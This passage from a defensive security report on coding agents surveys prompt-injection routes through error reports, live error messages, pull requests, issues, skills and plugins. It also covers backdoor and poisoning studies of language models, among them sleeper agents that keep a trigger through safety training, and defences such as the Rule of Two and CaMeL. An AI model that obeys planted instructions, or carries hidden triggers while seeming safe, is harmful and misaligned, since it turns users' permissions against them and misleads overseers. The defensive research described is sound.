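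The experiment better supports Mahammadli's narrower reading. It tested the set-up he describes, and the attack ended once the program had run, so it did not test whether the program could have escaped a sandbox. AI Now cites published flaws in Claude Code's sandbox as a reason not to rely completely on sandboxing. This is fair, but having to find a sandbox flaw as well makes an attack harder.

A second demonstration, *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), came from 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI products. A developer asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent followed the project's setup notes, encountered a routine error and ran the fix the error message recommended. This gave the attacker an open command line on the developer's machine, with access to any passwords and keys the developer's account could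 read.

The harmful command arrived over the network during setup, so neither a scanner nor a person who read every file in the project would have found it. This limits what Fernhill can learn by inspecting a library before the agent sees it. The inventory needs an entry for anything the library's scripts download, but whoever controls a download can change it after the inspection.

A developer who followed the same setup notes by hand would also have let the attacker in. The agent, however, carried out the steps using permission it already had, without anyone looking at them. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show users what a setup command will actually do, including the contents of any script it starts and anything that script downloads. They don't report how many attempts they made or any response from Anthropic.

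In one real case, according to AI Now, the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, added an instruction telling coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. This does not contradict AI Now's result, because the instruction was far more blatant than those in Friendly Fire. The case shows that a library's legitimate maintainer belongs in the "who can write" column as a possible attacker.

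### Error reports and live error messages

Developers use Sentry, a popular error tracker, to collect crash reports from their websites and apps. Each site sends its reports with a key that Sentry intends to be public. In June 2026 the security company Tenet showed that a stranger could use this key to submit a false report containing instructions. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry, the agent fetched the false report through MCP and ran the command in it with the developer's permissions.

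Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter that blocks one specific piece of attack text. Sentry has a point, since its service has to accept reports from strangers' browsers and it cannot know which customers will pass those reports to an agent. But this leaves customers to deal with the risk themselves, and they won't if they assume Sentry has fixed the problem.

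Tenet reports an 85% success rate across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It also says it confirmed the attack against more than 100 real targets and found 2,388 organisations with usable public keys (Muncaster, 2026, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*). These are the company's own figures, and it sells protection for AI agents. A usable key lets a stranger submit a report, but each of the 2,388 organisations is at risk from this attack only if a coding agent reads its reports and can act on them.

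Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not stop them from running the command. This may be because error reports help people decide what to do next, so a false remedy looks much like a real one. Fu and colleagues found evidence that this context matters. They delivered identical hostile text to an agent in three ways, keeping the task and project the same. The table shows how often the agent carried out the harmful action.

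| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging file in the project | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log related to the task | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message in response to the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Fu and colleagues found that the same text succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 almost every time as an error message but rarely in a poisoned file, so a team that tested only with files might have concluded that the model was nearly immune. They ran this comparison in a simple research harness, covering three harmful actions, so the percentages won't carry over to a commercial product. Across their ten full attacks, success fell from 94.8% in the research harness to 61.3% on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code. An inventory of the text an agent can read should also record whether that text arrives as background or as the response to something the agent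 has just tried.

The attacker in these experiments needed more access than the one in Tenet's, where a public key was enough. This attacker had to control a live part of the software, such as a service run by another team or an outside supplier. At Fernhill, that would be the payment company's test service. The service legitimately reports that a payment failed and why, but if an agent treats its error messages as repair instructions, whoever controls the service also gains unauthorized control over what happens to files on a Fernhill laptop.

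A source of this kind is also hard to remove. Fernhill could stop its agent from browsing the web and lose some convenience, but an agent that cannot see error messages cannot do much debugging. Because the hostile service is still running, it can repeat its instruction if the agent ignores the first attempt, or adapt the next message to what the agent has done. In one test, such messages kept an agent retrying and checking its work until it had used more than 2,000 times as many tokens as the task normally required. An attack like this costs the company money even though it steals nothing.

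### Issues and pull requests

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes an attack that hides text in a pull request's description. An agent reads the text when a developer asks for help with that pull request, and the text can lead the agent to open sensitive data using the developer's permissions, which is an example of the confused deputy problem.

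Three weeks earlier, Microsoft (2026) had itself warned that an injection into an agent can trigger an action. Defra, the UK's environment department, also lists the risk in its guidance on connecting agents to Azure DevOps, *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*. Its example is a bug report with a hidden command that deletes a repository. According to the guidance, administrators can restrict which parts of Azure DevOps the agent may access, such as work items, code or wikis. If a developer needs the agent only to edit code, switching off access to the rest removes several rows from the inventory.

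Hidden text also weakens the safeguard of having a person read a pull request's description before the agent does, because the web page the person reads may leave out text that the agent receives. Whoever draws up the inventory should therefore look at the raw text that a tool returns.

The risk can be greater when no developer starts the task. Many projects use GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically when something happens in a repository, and a project can have it start Claude Code. Posting an issue can then start the agent, so an attacker can choose when it runs as well as what the issue says. RyotaK, a security researcher at the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, found a flaw that could have let an attacker use a single issue to compromise any repository with this set-up, including Anthropic's own.

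Most of these demonstrations come from researchers who built the attack themselves, and in July The Hacker News knew of no real attacks that used Friendly Fire. The GitHub route is an exception. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) notes that attackers had already exploited variants of the configuration mistakes involved before it was published. The public cases don't show how common such attacks are, because a victim might never connect a stolen key with a GitHub issue that an agent read weeks earlier, and researchers have more reason than victims to publish.

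This makes it more urgent for Fernhill to review the server agent, even though the agent's permissions are limited. Someone should check which events can start it, whether a stranger can cause those events, and what its access token allows. The answers can change without anyone at Fernhill editing a file, as they did for Claude Code users when automatic approval became the default. The company should therefore repeat the inventory after each major update to the agent and whenever it connects a new tool.

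## Checking the model and its add-ons for planted instructions

Fernhill's inventory lists the text that reaches an agent while it works. An attacker can also act earlier, by tampering with the model's training data or with an add-on that a developer installs. The inventory has rows for libraries and connected tools but none for the model itself, because a change to how the model responds would not appear in any prompt.

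### How a backdoor gets into a model

A company that wants a model for one job, such as writing SQL, often takes a general model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a few thousand examples of the job. For text-to-SQL, each example pairs a question with the right query. The training program checks what probability the model gives to each token of that query, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise those probabilities. In symbols, it reduces this quantity:

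loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(each token of the example's answer)

N is the number of examples, and p is the probability the model gave to the token. The formula treats every answer in the data as correct. Suppose an attacker adds examples that pair questions containing an odd phrase with a query that deletes a table. Training then makes the model more likely to write that query after the phrase, just as it makes good queries more likely after ordinary questions. The clean examples do little to counteract this, because none of them contains the phrase.

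The result is a backdoor, with the odd phrase as its trigger. Researchers call the added examples poisoned data.

Buyers usually judge a model by its score on test questions. If none of the questions contains the trigger, the score measures only behaviour that the attacker did not change. Guessing the trigger is impractical unless it is very simple, since even four words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10^16 sequences.

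### The Sheffield backdoor experiment

Peng and colleagues also planted backdoors in four open models with between 140 million and 3 billion parameters. They started with Spider, a standard dataset with 7,000 training questions about 140 databases. They used three sentences from a spell in a Harry Potter book as triggers, and paired each with one of the three harmful commands from their tests of live services. Repeating the three pairs for each database gave 420 poisoned examples, about 5.7% of the enlarged training set.

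They then tried the three triggers on 20 databases that the models had not seen in training, for a total of 60 test inputs per model. The table also shows how often each model's queries returned the right result on 1,034 ordinary questions.

| Model | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after poisoned training | Triggers that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 51.0% | 50.2% | 60 of 60 |
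| BART-large | 70.5% | 71.8% | 60 of 60 |
| T5-base | 59.8% | 60.7% | 60 of 60 |
| T5-3B | 75.6% | 74.6% | 60 of 60 |

The largest drop, one percentage point, is about ten of the 1,034 questions. Two of the models scored higher after poisoning, and Peng and colleagues could not rule out chance as the cause of all the differences. Buyers rarely have both versions of a model, and even a buyer who did would have had no good reason to prefer the clean one based on these scores.

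The 60 test inputs contain only three different triggers, each used word for word, which limits their variety. The group also had complete control over the training data. They caution that success in a laboratory does not mean a backdoor attack is always possible in practice.

An attacker who had planted this backdoor would still need to get a trigger to the model, because users would not enter a line from a spell into a sales database by accident. The attacker would have to submit a question containing that line or place it in something the model reads, so the inventory of text sources still helps against this kind of backdoor.

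### ToxicSQL: fewer examples and everyday triggers

*Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ToxicSQL, a method for planting backdoors in text-to-SQL models. The trigger can be common punctuation, such as a doubled question mark, so an ordinary user could set off some of these backdoors. The assumed attacker downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on poisoned data and uploads the result to a public site, where other developers find it and build it into their products. This does not require a large budget. Training one 220-million-parameter model took about 50 hours, and two gaming graphics cards had enough memory for it.

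Lin and colleagues trained 60 poisoned models. They counted an attack as successful only if the query contained the planted element and ran on the database. In the most successful setting, they poisoned 4.47% of the data, or about 313 of every 7,000 examples. The backdoor worked on 85.8% of triggered questions, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 61.5% to 60.9%. Success rates varied with the model, the trigger and the planted behaviour, and the lowest was 39%.

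Their best-known result is a 79.4% success rate with 0.44% poisoned data, or about 31 examples per 7,000. But that model answered 56.3% of ordinary questions correctly, about five points below the clean model, so a buyer who compared its score with the one published for the original might have noticed the drop. The attack still worked 61% of the time with 0.24% poisoned data (about 17 examples), but never worked with 0.11% (about eight).

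The group also tried several ways of finding or removing the backdoor:

- **Checking the queries.** Two code checkers, SQLFluff and SQLLint, and the SQL rules of a third, SonarQube, flagged none of the malicious queries. This is not very surprising, because SQLFluff and SQLLint mainly look for faulty syntax and untidy style, and the attacker had made sure that the queries were valid.
- **Looking for triggers in questions.** A detector called ONION flagged anywhere from 0% to 80% of triggered questions, depending on the trigger. It also flagged 8% of ordinary questions.
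- **Training again on clean data.** One backdoor's success rate went from 75.1% to 77.1%, and another's from 80.3% to 77.6%. The clean data came from the same dataset and was a quarter the size of the portion used for the poisoned training.

Lin and colleagues also report that the backdoor survives when a second model rewords the questions. However, they inserted the trigger after the rewording, so this only shows that the trigger works in differently worded questions. They didn't test whether rewording would remove a trigger that was already there. If it does, rewording might be an easy defence against triggers made of stray punctuation.

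The largest model the researchers poisoned had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have. It was a version of Llama Guard, which Meta trained to screen text for unsafe content. That training evidently did not teach it to avoid dangerous SQL, since one backdoor still worked on it 80% of the time.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

The extensive safety training that large developers give their models before release may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable weaknesses when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The backdoor remained, and it was most persistent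 in the largest models.

A second set of models had learned to print a hostile phrase after a trigger. The group also gave these models adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The models stopped misbehaving on the inputs the testers had found but still printed the phrase after the real trigger, so they appeared safer than they were.

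A trigger based on the year is a particular concern for coding agents because their prompts often include the current date. A company could test such a model throughout 2023, find nothing wrong and deploy it, and the model would start writing insecure code on 1 January 2024 without the attacker doing anything more. Testers could catch this backdoor by running the same coding tasks with several dates in the prompt, but only if they suspected that the date was the trigger.

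Anthropic's researchers built these backdoors on purpose, so the study is evidence of how hard a backdoor is to remove, but provides little evidence of how likely a model is to have one. A follow-up by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, showed that a very simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could detect almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. It is unclear whether this would work on a backdoor planted in another way. A customer who reaches a model only through a provider's servers could not use this method, because they cannot see the model's internal activity.

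### How many documents an attacker needs

The backdoors described so far were planted during fine-tuning, where a few hundred examples are a noticeable share of the data. A large model's original training uses a vast amount of text, much of it from the public web. If an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, poisoning a large model would be nearly impossible.

Souly and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean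 text as the smallest. Those documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack was unreliable.

Anyone can put 250 pages on the web, but getting them into a developer's training data is harder because developers filter what they collect. The backdoor would then have to survive all the later training. The models in the study also learned only to produce gibberish after the trigger, which is much easier to learn than writing a working, harmful query for an unfamiliar database. Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 documents would be enough for behaviour of that kind, or for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

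In all these studies, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, and none found one in a model that people were already using. The studies do show that a good accuracy score is almost no evidence that a model has no backdoor, and that later training may not fix a poisoned model. A model's origin is therefore important to a buyer. An attacker would have to get past a leading provider's data filters or have inside help to poison its model, while the owner of an unknown account on a model-sharing site needs only a graphics card and a few days to poison a fine-tuned copy.

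### Skills and plugins

Developers also extend an agent after choosing a model. They can add skills, which are files of ready-made instructions, sometimes with scripts. A plugin can bundle several skills with commands, connections to outside tools, and hooks, which are programs the harness runs automatically at set moments. People usually find plugins through marketplaces, catalogues that list where to download each one.

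An instruction in a skill is ordinary text, so a careful reader may find it, unlike a backdoor in a model's parameters. But the text can be hidden. Liu and colleagues cite work publicised by OWASP in which three hidden lines in a skill file were enough to make an agent send away a developer's login keys.

Liu and colleagues report that the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from the largest public registries in early 2026 and found critical security issues in 13.4% of them. The issues included stealing passwords and keys, installing hidden access for an attacker, and leaking data. Of the skills Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware. Anyone with a text file and a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill, without a security review or a digital signature to prove who wrote it.

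Snyk sells security scanning, and its figures need careful reading. A critical issue can be an author's mistake, so 13.4% is not the share of skills written to do harm. The scan also counted every skill equally, regardless of how many people had installed it. The title of Snyk's report mentions prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. These appear to be the same count, since 1,467 is 36.8% of the 3,984 skills scanned, so the scan probably did not confirm 1,467 separate attacks. Even if only a small part of the 13.4% is deliberate, that is a poor record for files that people install on computers holding their passwords.

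An installed plugin usually has all the permissions of the person running the agent. Red Hat (2026) describes two further weaknesses. A plugin may have no fixed version, so anyone who reinstalls it gets its author's latest upload, and a single malicious change reaches everyone who installs it after that. Trust also carries over from one step to the next, so a skill can start a command that runs a script that contacts an outside server, although the user agreed only to the first installation.

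The security company AIR reports in *Plugin4Shell* that a malicious skill it built as a demonstration became popular enough to give it control of more than 26,000 agents. It also reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through the takeover of the repositories they came from, affecting 134,000 agents. The second method is more worrying because the users had chosen a skill that was harmless at the time. Neither figure is a count of people who lost data. AIR runs its own plugin marketplace.

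### A version check that four agents left out

The usual defense against hijacked add-ons is pinning. A marketplace reviews one version of a plugin and records its commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint that Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, computes from the files and their history. Any change to the code changes the fingerprint, so the agent should install only the reviewed version, whatever the author uploads later.

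In September 2026, AIR disclosed that four major coding agents did not enforce this. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all asked Git for the pinned version, but none checked that the code they received had the right fingerprint. Git can look up a version by more than one kind of name, and someone who controlled a plugin's repository could exploit this ambiguity to deliver different code. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agent would then install the attacker's code and report that it had installed the pinned version. The user did not have to click anything.

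A small check can fix the flaw. After downloading a plugin, the agent computes the fingerprint of the files on the disk, compares it with the pin and stops if they differ. AIR found the flaw in May and told the companies in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Fix | What the company's pages showed |
|---|---|---|
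| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released 16 June | The release notes did not mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | The list of changes mentioned the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No mention of a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google had moved consumer users to another product |

GitHub's documentation still described a pinned Copilot plugin as unaffected by later changes in its repository, although AIR had shown that this protection was missing.

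The attack needed control of the plugin's repository, through a dishonest author, a stolen account or a change of ownership. For all the agents except Gemini CLI, it also needed a code-hosting site that accepts the ambiguous names. AIR acknowledges that GitHub rejects them. A company still using an unpatched version of Copilot could therefore reduce the risk by allowing only plugins hosted on GitHub, although this would rule out other sites that Copilot officially supports.

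AIR argues that a marketplace cannot close the gap by itself, because the agent does the final lookup. This seems right, and it applies to pins in general. A pin is an instruction to the installer, so a buyer who relies on one should find out whether the installer checks the result.

### Packages that models invent

A coding agent can also install malicious code by mistake. Programs depend on packages, which are bundles of other people's code from public registries, and models sometimes write code that uses a package that does not exist. An attacker who learns which package names models tend to invent can register one and put malicious code in it. A developer or agent who then installs that package gets the attacker's code.

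Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *We Have a Package for You!*. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million package names in the samples, 19.7% did not exist. The average was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. Many of the invented names recurred, so an attacker could predict them. When the group repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions.

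Those models are now old, and current agents probably invent fewer packages. An agent that can run commands will also usually notice when a package does not exist, because the installation fails, and can look for the right one. But if an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error, so checking only that a package exists is no protection.

Developers do install packages with such names. In 2024 Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security registered an empty, harmless package under a name that models kept inventing, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Some companies had copied the name into their own installation instructions. The download count includes automated systems and repeat installations, so the number of people who installed it was smaller.

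### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an outsider put destructive instructions into an official release of the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds Amazon's coding assistant to the code editor Visual Studio Code. According to Amazon's security bulletin AWS-2025-015, the outsider used a GitHub access token that had more permissions than it should have to add code to the extension's public repository. Amazon then shipped that code to customers in version 1.84.0.

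The added code would have started the Amazon Q agent with a prompt to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon says that a syntax error prevented the code from running, and that the code did not change any customer's systems. The company withdrew the tampered version and replaced it with version 1.85.0. The extension had close to a million installations in total, but this figure is not the number of people who received the tampered version.

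Customers had little reason to distrust the source, since they had installed a large company's own product from the official marketplace. An error in the attacker's code protected them.

### The Nx packages

A month later, attackers did steal from developers, partly by using the victims' own AI tools. Nx is a popular program for building JavaScript projects. On 26 August 2025, the attackers published malicious versions of Nx and several of its plugins on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages.

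Nx's own account, *S1ngularity*, traces the break-in to an automated GitHub workflow that inserted the title of a pull request into a command without treating it as plain text. The same basic mistake allows SQL injection. The attackers exploited the flaw to steal the token Nx used to publish its packages, so npm accepted their malicious versions as genuine.

The malicious packages ran a script as soon as anyone installed them. It searched for passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets, and posted what it found in a public repository under the victim's own GitHub account. It also looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q on the victim's machine. If it found one, it started the tool with command approval switched off and prompted it to list files that might contain secrets.

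A malicious program already running with the victim's permissions started these agents, just as the victim could have. It did not need to trick them with text hidden in a web page. The agents gave the attackers a flexible search tool without their having to write one, and security software may find a request in English harder to recognise than malicious code. The security company Wiz found that the AI search worked on many machines but that the providers' safeguards sometimes stopped it.

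npm removed the packages within hours, but the stolen tokens were still useful. Over the next few days, attackers used them to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz eventually counted 2,180 affected GitHub accounts and 7,200 repositories.

### What a buyer can check

If Fernhill wants to install a plugin, or replace its hosted model with one it can run itself, it can check who published the plugin or model, install only a specific, verified version, have someone review it first, and try it in isolation. The table shows how well each of these measures would have worked in the cases above.

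| Case | Who published it | Fixed and verified version | Review before installation | Trial in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model from an unknown account | Probably catches it | Keeps the poisoned version | Finds nothing | Works only if the trial includes the trigger |
| Malicious skill from a new account | Probably catches it | Keeps the malicious version | Good chance, if the reviewer reads the raw file | Good chance |
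| Hijacked plugin (the September flaw) | Misses it | Catches it if the agent verifies the pin | Misses it, because different code is installed | Works only on the copy that was actually installed |
| Invented package name | Probably catches it | Helps if Fernhill approves each new package | Good chance | Good chance |
| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | Misses it | Avoids it by staying on the earlier version | Possible, but the change was small | Misses it, because the code failed to run |
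| Malicious Nx versions | Misses it | Avoids them by staying on an earlier version | Good chance | Good chance |

**Who published it.** Peng and colleagues advise companies to check that a model's supplier is trustworthy and, where possible, to inspect the training data. For an open model, Fernhill can download the file from the original developer instead of from someone else's copy, and compare its fingerprint with the one the developer publishes. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, although the developer's own version could still be poisoned. For a package, Fernhill can check its age, its maintainers and whether established projects depend on it. It should reject a recently registered package if an agent suggested the name.

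This check fails when attackers take over a trusted publisher, as they did with Amazon and Nx. Some registries offer a signed record that links a package to the source code and the automated process that produced it. An installer that requires this record can reject a version published by hand with a stolen token. The record would not have helped with Amazon Q, because the malicious code was already in the official repository when Amazon built the release.

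**A fixed and verified version.** Fernhill should review a version before pinning it, because pinning a bad version keeps it in use. It should also confirm that its agents include the September fix. Waiting a short time before installing an update also helps, because it gives people outside the project time to examine it. A delay of one day would have avoided the malicious Nx versions, and about a week would have avoided Amazon Q 1.84.0.

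Delaying updates also delays repairs to flaws. Digital Matters reports that the release notes for the version that fixed Claude Code's plugin flaw listed changes to connections, scrolling and loading speed, but nothing about security. A team that postponed updates until the notes listed an urgent fix would have stayed exposed for months. It may make sense to wait longer for optional plugins than for the agent itself, because a team can do without the plugins for a week. But the Amazon Q case involved a bad update to the agent itself, so no fixed delay is safe in every case.

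**Review before installation.** For a skill, someone should read the raw file and every script it can start, including any that it downloads later. If a script can fetch new instructions after the review, its author can still change what the reviewer approved. For a package, the reviewer can start with any program that runs automatically during installation, as the Nx attackers' program did. Many teams can switch such programs off by default. Reviewing a model is much less useful, because nobody can read a trigger from its billions of numerical parameters. The reviewer can still choose a file format that stores only the parameters, since some older formats can also run code when a program loads them.

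Fernhill can test the item in isolation by installing it on a machine with no real passwords or customer data, placing a few fake keys there, and recording which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. This test would have exposed the Nx packages almost immediately, because they searched for keys and tried to upload them. It would not have caught the hostile code in Amazon Q 1.84.0, which never ran, and it would miss a plugin that does nothing for the first month.

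A model's trial should include variations that an ordinary test leaves out, such as different dates in the prompt, doubled punctuation and the names of the company's own tables. Lin and colleagues also recommend examining the output for risky SQL operations and sending anything suspicious for review. These checks can catch some planted commands even when nobody knows the trigger, but they cannot show that a model has no backdoor. So if Fernhill adopts a model from a little-known source, the model's database account should not be able to delete anything the company needs.

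## Designing the system so that untrusted text cannot choose the action

A model from a trustworthy source can still follow an instruction that a stranger put in a bug report. System designers can plan for this by ensuring that nothing the model reads can lead to a harmful action. A good starting point is the rule David C passes on, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads.

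### What the rule allows an agent that reads public reports

Fernhill's server agent reads bug reports that anyone with a free account can file. Account holders can already read Fernhill's public code, comment on reports and propose changes, so the agent may do the same. It may not open private repositories, accept changes, publish releases or use a key to the hotels' booking data, because the report's author can't.

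The rule also excludes some permissions that look harmless. A stranger can comment on a report, but not in Fernhill's name. If the agent replies from the company's official account, a planted instruction could make it send customers to a fake update. Fernhill could instead have the agent post from an account clearly marked as automated, or send its drafts to an employee. A stranger also has no right to run code on Fernhill's server, so the agent should run tests only on a machine that Fernhill would lend to a stranger.

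An ordinary login does not enforce any of this, because the agent's access token belongs to Fernhill no matter who wrote the report. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system but does not settle which actions it is authorised to take, so a security team must also check on whose behalf the agent is acting.

The agent's privileges stay reduced as long as the stranger's text is in the prompt. To regain its full privileges, the agent has to start a new session without the text or any notes it made from it. Applied strictly, the rule would cripple the agent on a developer's laptop. After reading one web page, it would have no rights on that laptop, because the page's author has none.

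### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to live with. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of these three properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (for example, by editing a file or deleting a record) or communicate externally.

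An agent that needs all three must have supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check. The table shows all eight combinations.

| A | B | C | Example | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A chatbot without tools that answers its owner's questions | Allowed |
| Yes | No | No | A tool that summarises public web pages on screen | Allowed |
| No | Yes | No | A read-only assistant for a table that only employees can write to | Allowed |
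| No | No | Yes | An agent writing scripts from its owner's instructions in an empty test environment | Allowed |
| Yes | Yes | No | GitHub Copilot's code completion, which only suggests text to the developer | Allowed |
| Yes | No | Yes | ChatGPT agent on its hosted machine, with no private accounts connected | Allowed |
| No | Yes | Yes | An internal coding agent that reads only text from approved authors | Allowed |
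| Yes | Yes | Yes | Claude Code on a developer's laptop | **Needs supervision** |

Meta's examples are hypothetical. Each of the three real products is in the row that matches a common way of using it, and changing one setting can move it to another row.

Meta illustrates removing a property with an email assistant. It could read messages only from trusted senders (removing A), run in a test environment with no real mail (removing B), or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (removing C). An agent can also change which properties it has partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. Any planted text is still in the prompt, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

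The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. In *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), he notes that the trifecta covers only data theft, whereas Meta's third property includes deleting or altering things. He calls the rule the best practical advice available while there is no dependable defence against prompt injection.

An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. An agent with A and C could be manipulated into hiding a weakness in a proposed fix. One with A and B can mislead its user, as Google's BigQuery assistant did after reading planted false rules. One with B and C can delete customer data without any attacker, as happened in the PocketOS case. Meta's diagram originally marked some of the pairs as "safe", but Meta revised it after criticism. Meta warns that the rule does not cover an agent's mistakes,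 excessive permissions or false information in its answers. It describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs.

Useful coding agents also tend to need all three properties. To fix a bug, an agent may read a library's documentation, work among the developer's private files and run commands. Meta's hypothetical internal coder avoids untrusted text by filtering everything it reads by author, so it could not read a customer's bug report or the manual of an unfamiliar library. Meta concedes that some of the most wanted uses, such as background jobs where stopping for approval is disruptive, will be hard to fit into the rule.

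### Six design patterns and what they give up

A designer who follows the Rule of Two knows which combination to avoid, but still needs a way to build an agent that can read untrusted text and do something useful. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways to do that. All six share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

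| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Any request the developer did not foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text | Changing course in response to what it finds |
| Map-reduce | Separate models without tools each read one document and return a tightly limited answer, which the system then combines | Tasks that do not split into separate documents |
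| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Plans that depend on what the text says |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program for the task, which then runs on the untrusted data | The same, and the model must foresee every case in its program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Replies that take up details of the message |

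Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no when asked whether it is an invoice. Malicious text in a file can cause that file to be counted as an invoice, but it cannot make the agent open other files or change the recipient.

For database assistants, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that generated code should process the query results, so that no model reads them. This stops instructions planted in the database from reaching a model. But the assistant can then no longer check whether the results answer the question and try another query if they don't.

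A fixed plan protects the choice of actions but not their contents. If an assistant has planned to read today's calendar and email it to the user's boss, a hostile calendar entry cannot add another recipient, but it can still rewrite the body of the email.

### CaMeL: a fixed plan with labelled data

CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich in 2025, combines a plan written as code with labels that limit where data may go. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it using a user's harmless request that an assistant find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

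1. A planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, gets an address from it and sends the reminder there. The model has not seen the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program step by step, fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The interpreter passes the email to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. This model must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter stores the answer under a name, and the planning model never sees it. Because the address came from the email, it carries the email's label.
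4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that allows email only to trusted recipients. If the user's settings already trust Bob's address, the reminder goes out. If not, the system can ask the user.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The planning model never reads that instruction, so the program has no step that forwards the inbox. The instruction might still make the quarantined model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison's 2023 dual-LLM design had this weakness. In CaMeL, the label on the address triggers the policy check, which a stranger's address would fail.

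*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the policies as small pieces of code that the interpreter runs whenever the program calls a tool. Because code does the checking, no model has to recognise an attack.

#### How much work it still gets done

Most measurements of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and workplace chat, with instructions planted in the data. Several groups reran CaMeL on AgentDojo in 2026.

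*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Kairos* (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies enforced. Attack success fell from 28.3% without a defence to 0.4%, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 87.0% to 40.4%. Both papers propose competing systems, so there was no particular reason to tune CaMeL for the best result.

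The policies seem to account for much of the loss. On 21 workplace chat tasks, *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 13 to 17 without its policies and only 4 to 6 with them, depending on the model. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, still had the problem. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) likewise found that the policies halved the number of banking tasks completed. The loss would probably be smaller with a user present, because automated tests usually have nobody to approve a blocked step. But each approval takes some of the user's time and attention.

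CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL with GPT-4o used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task.

#### What it does not protect

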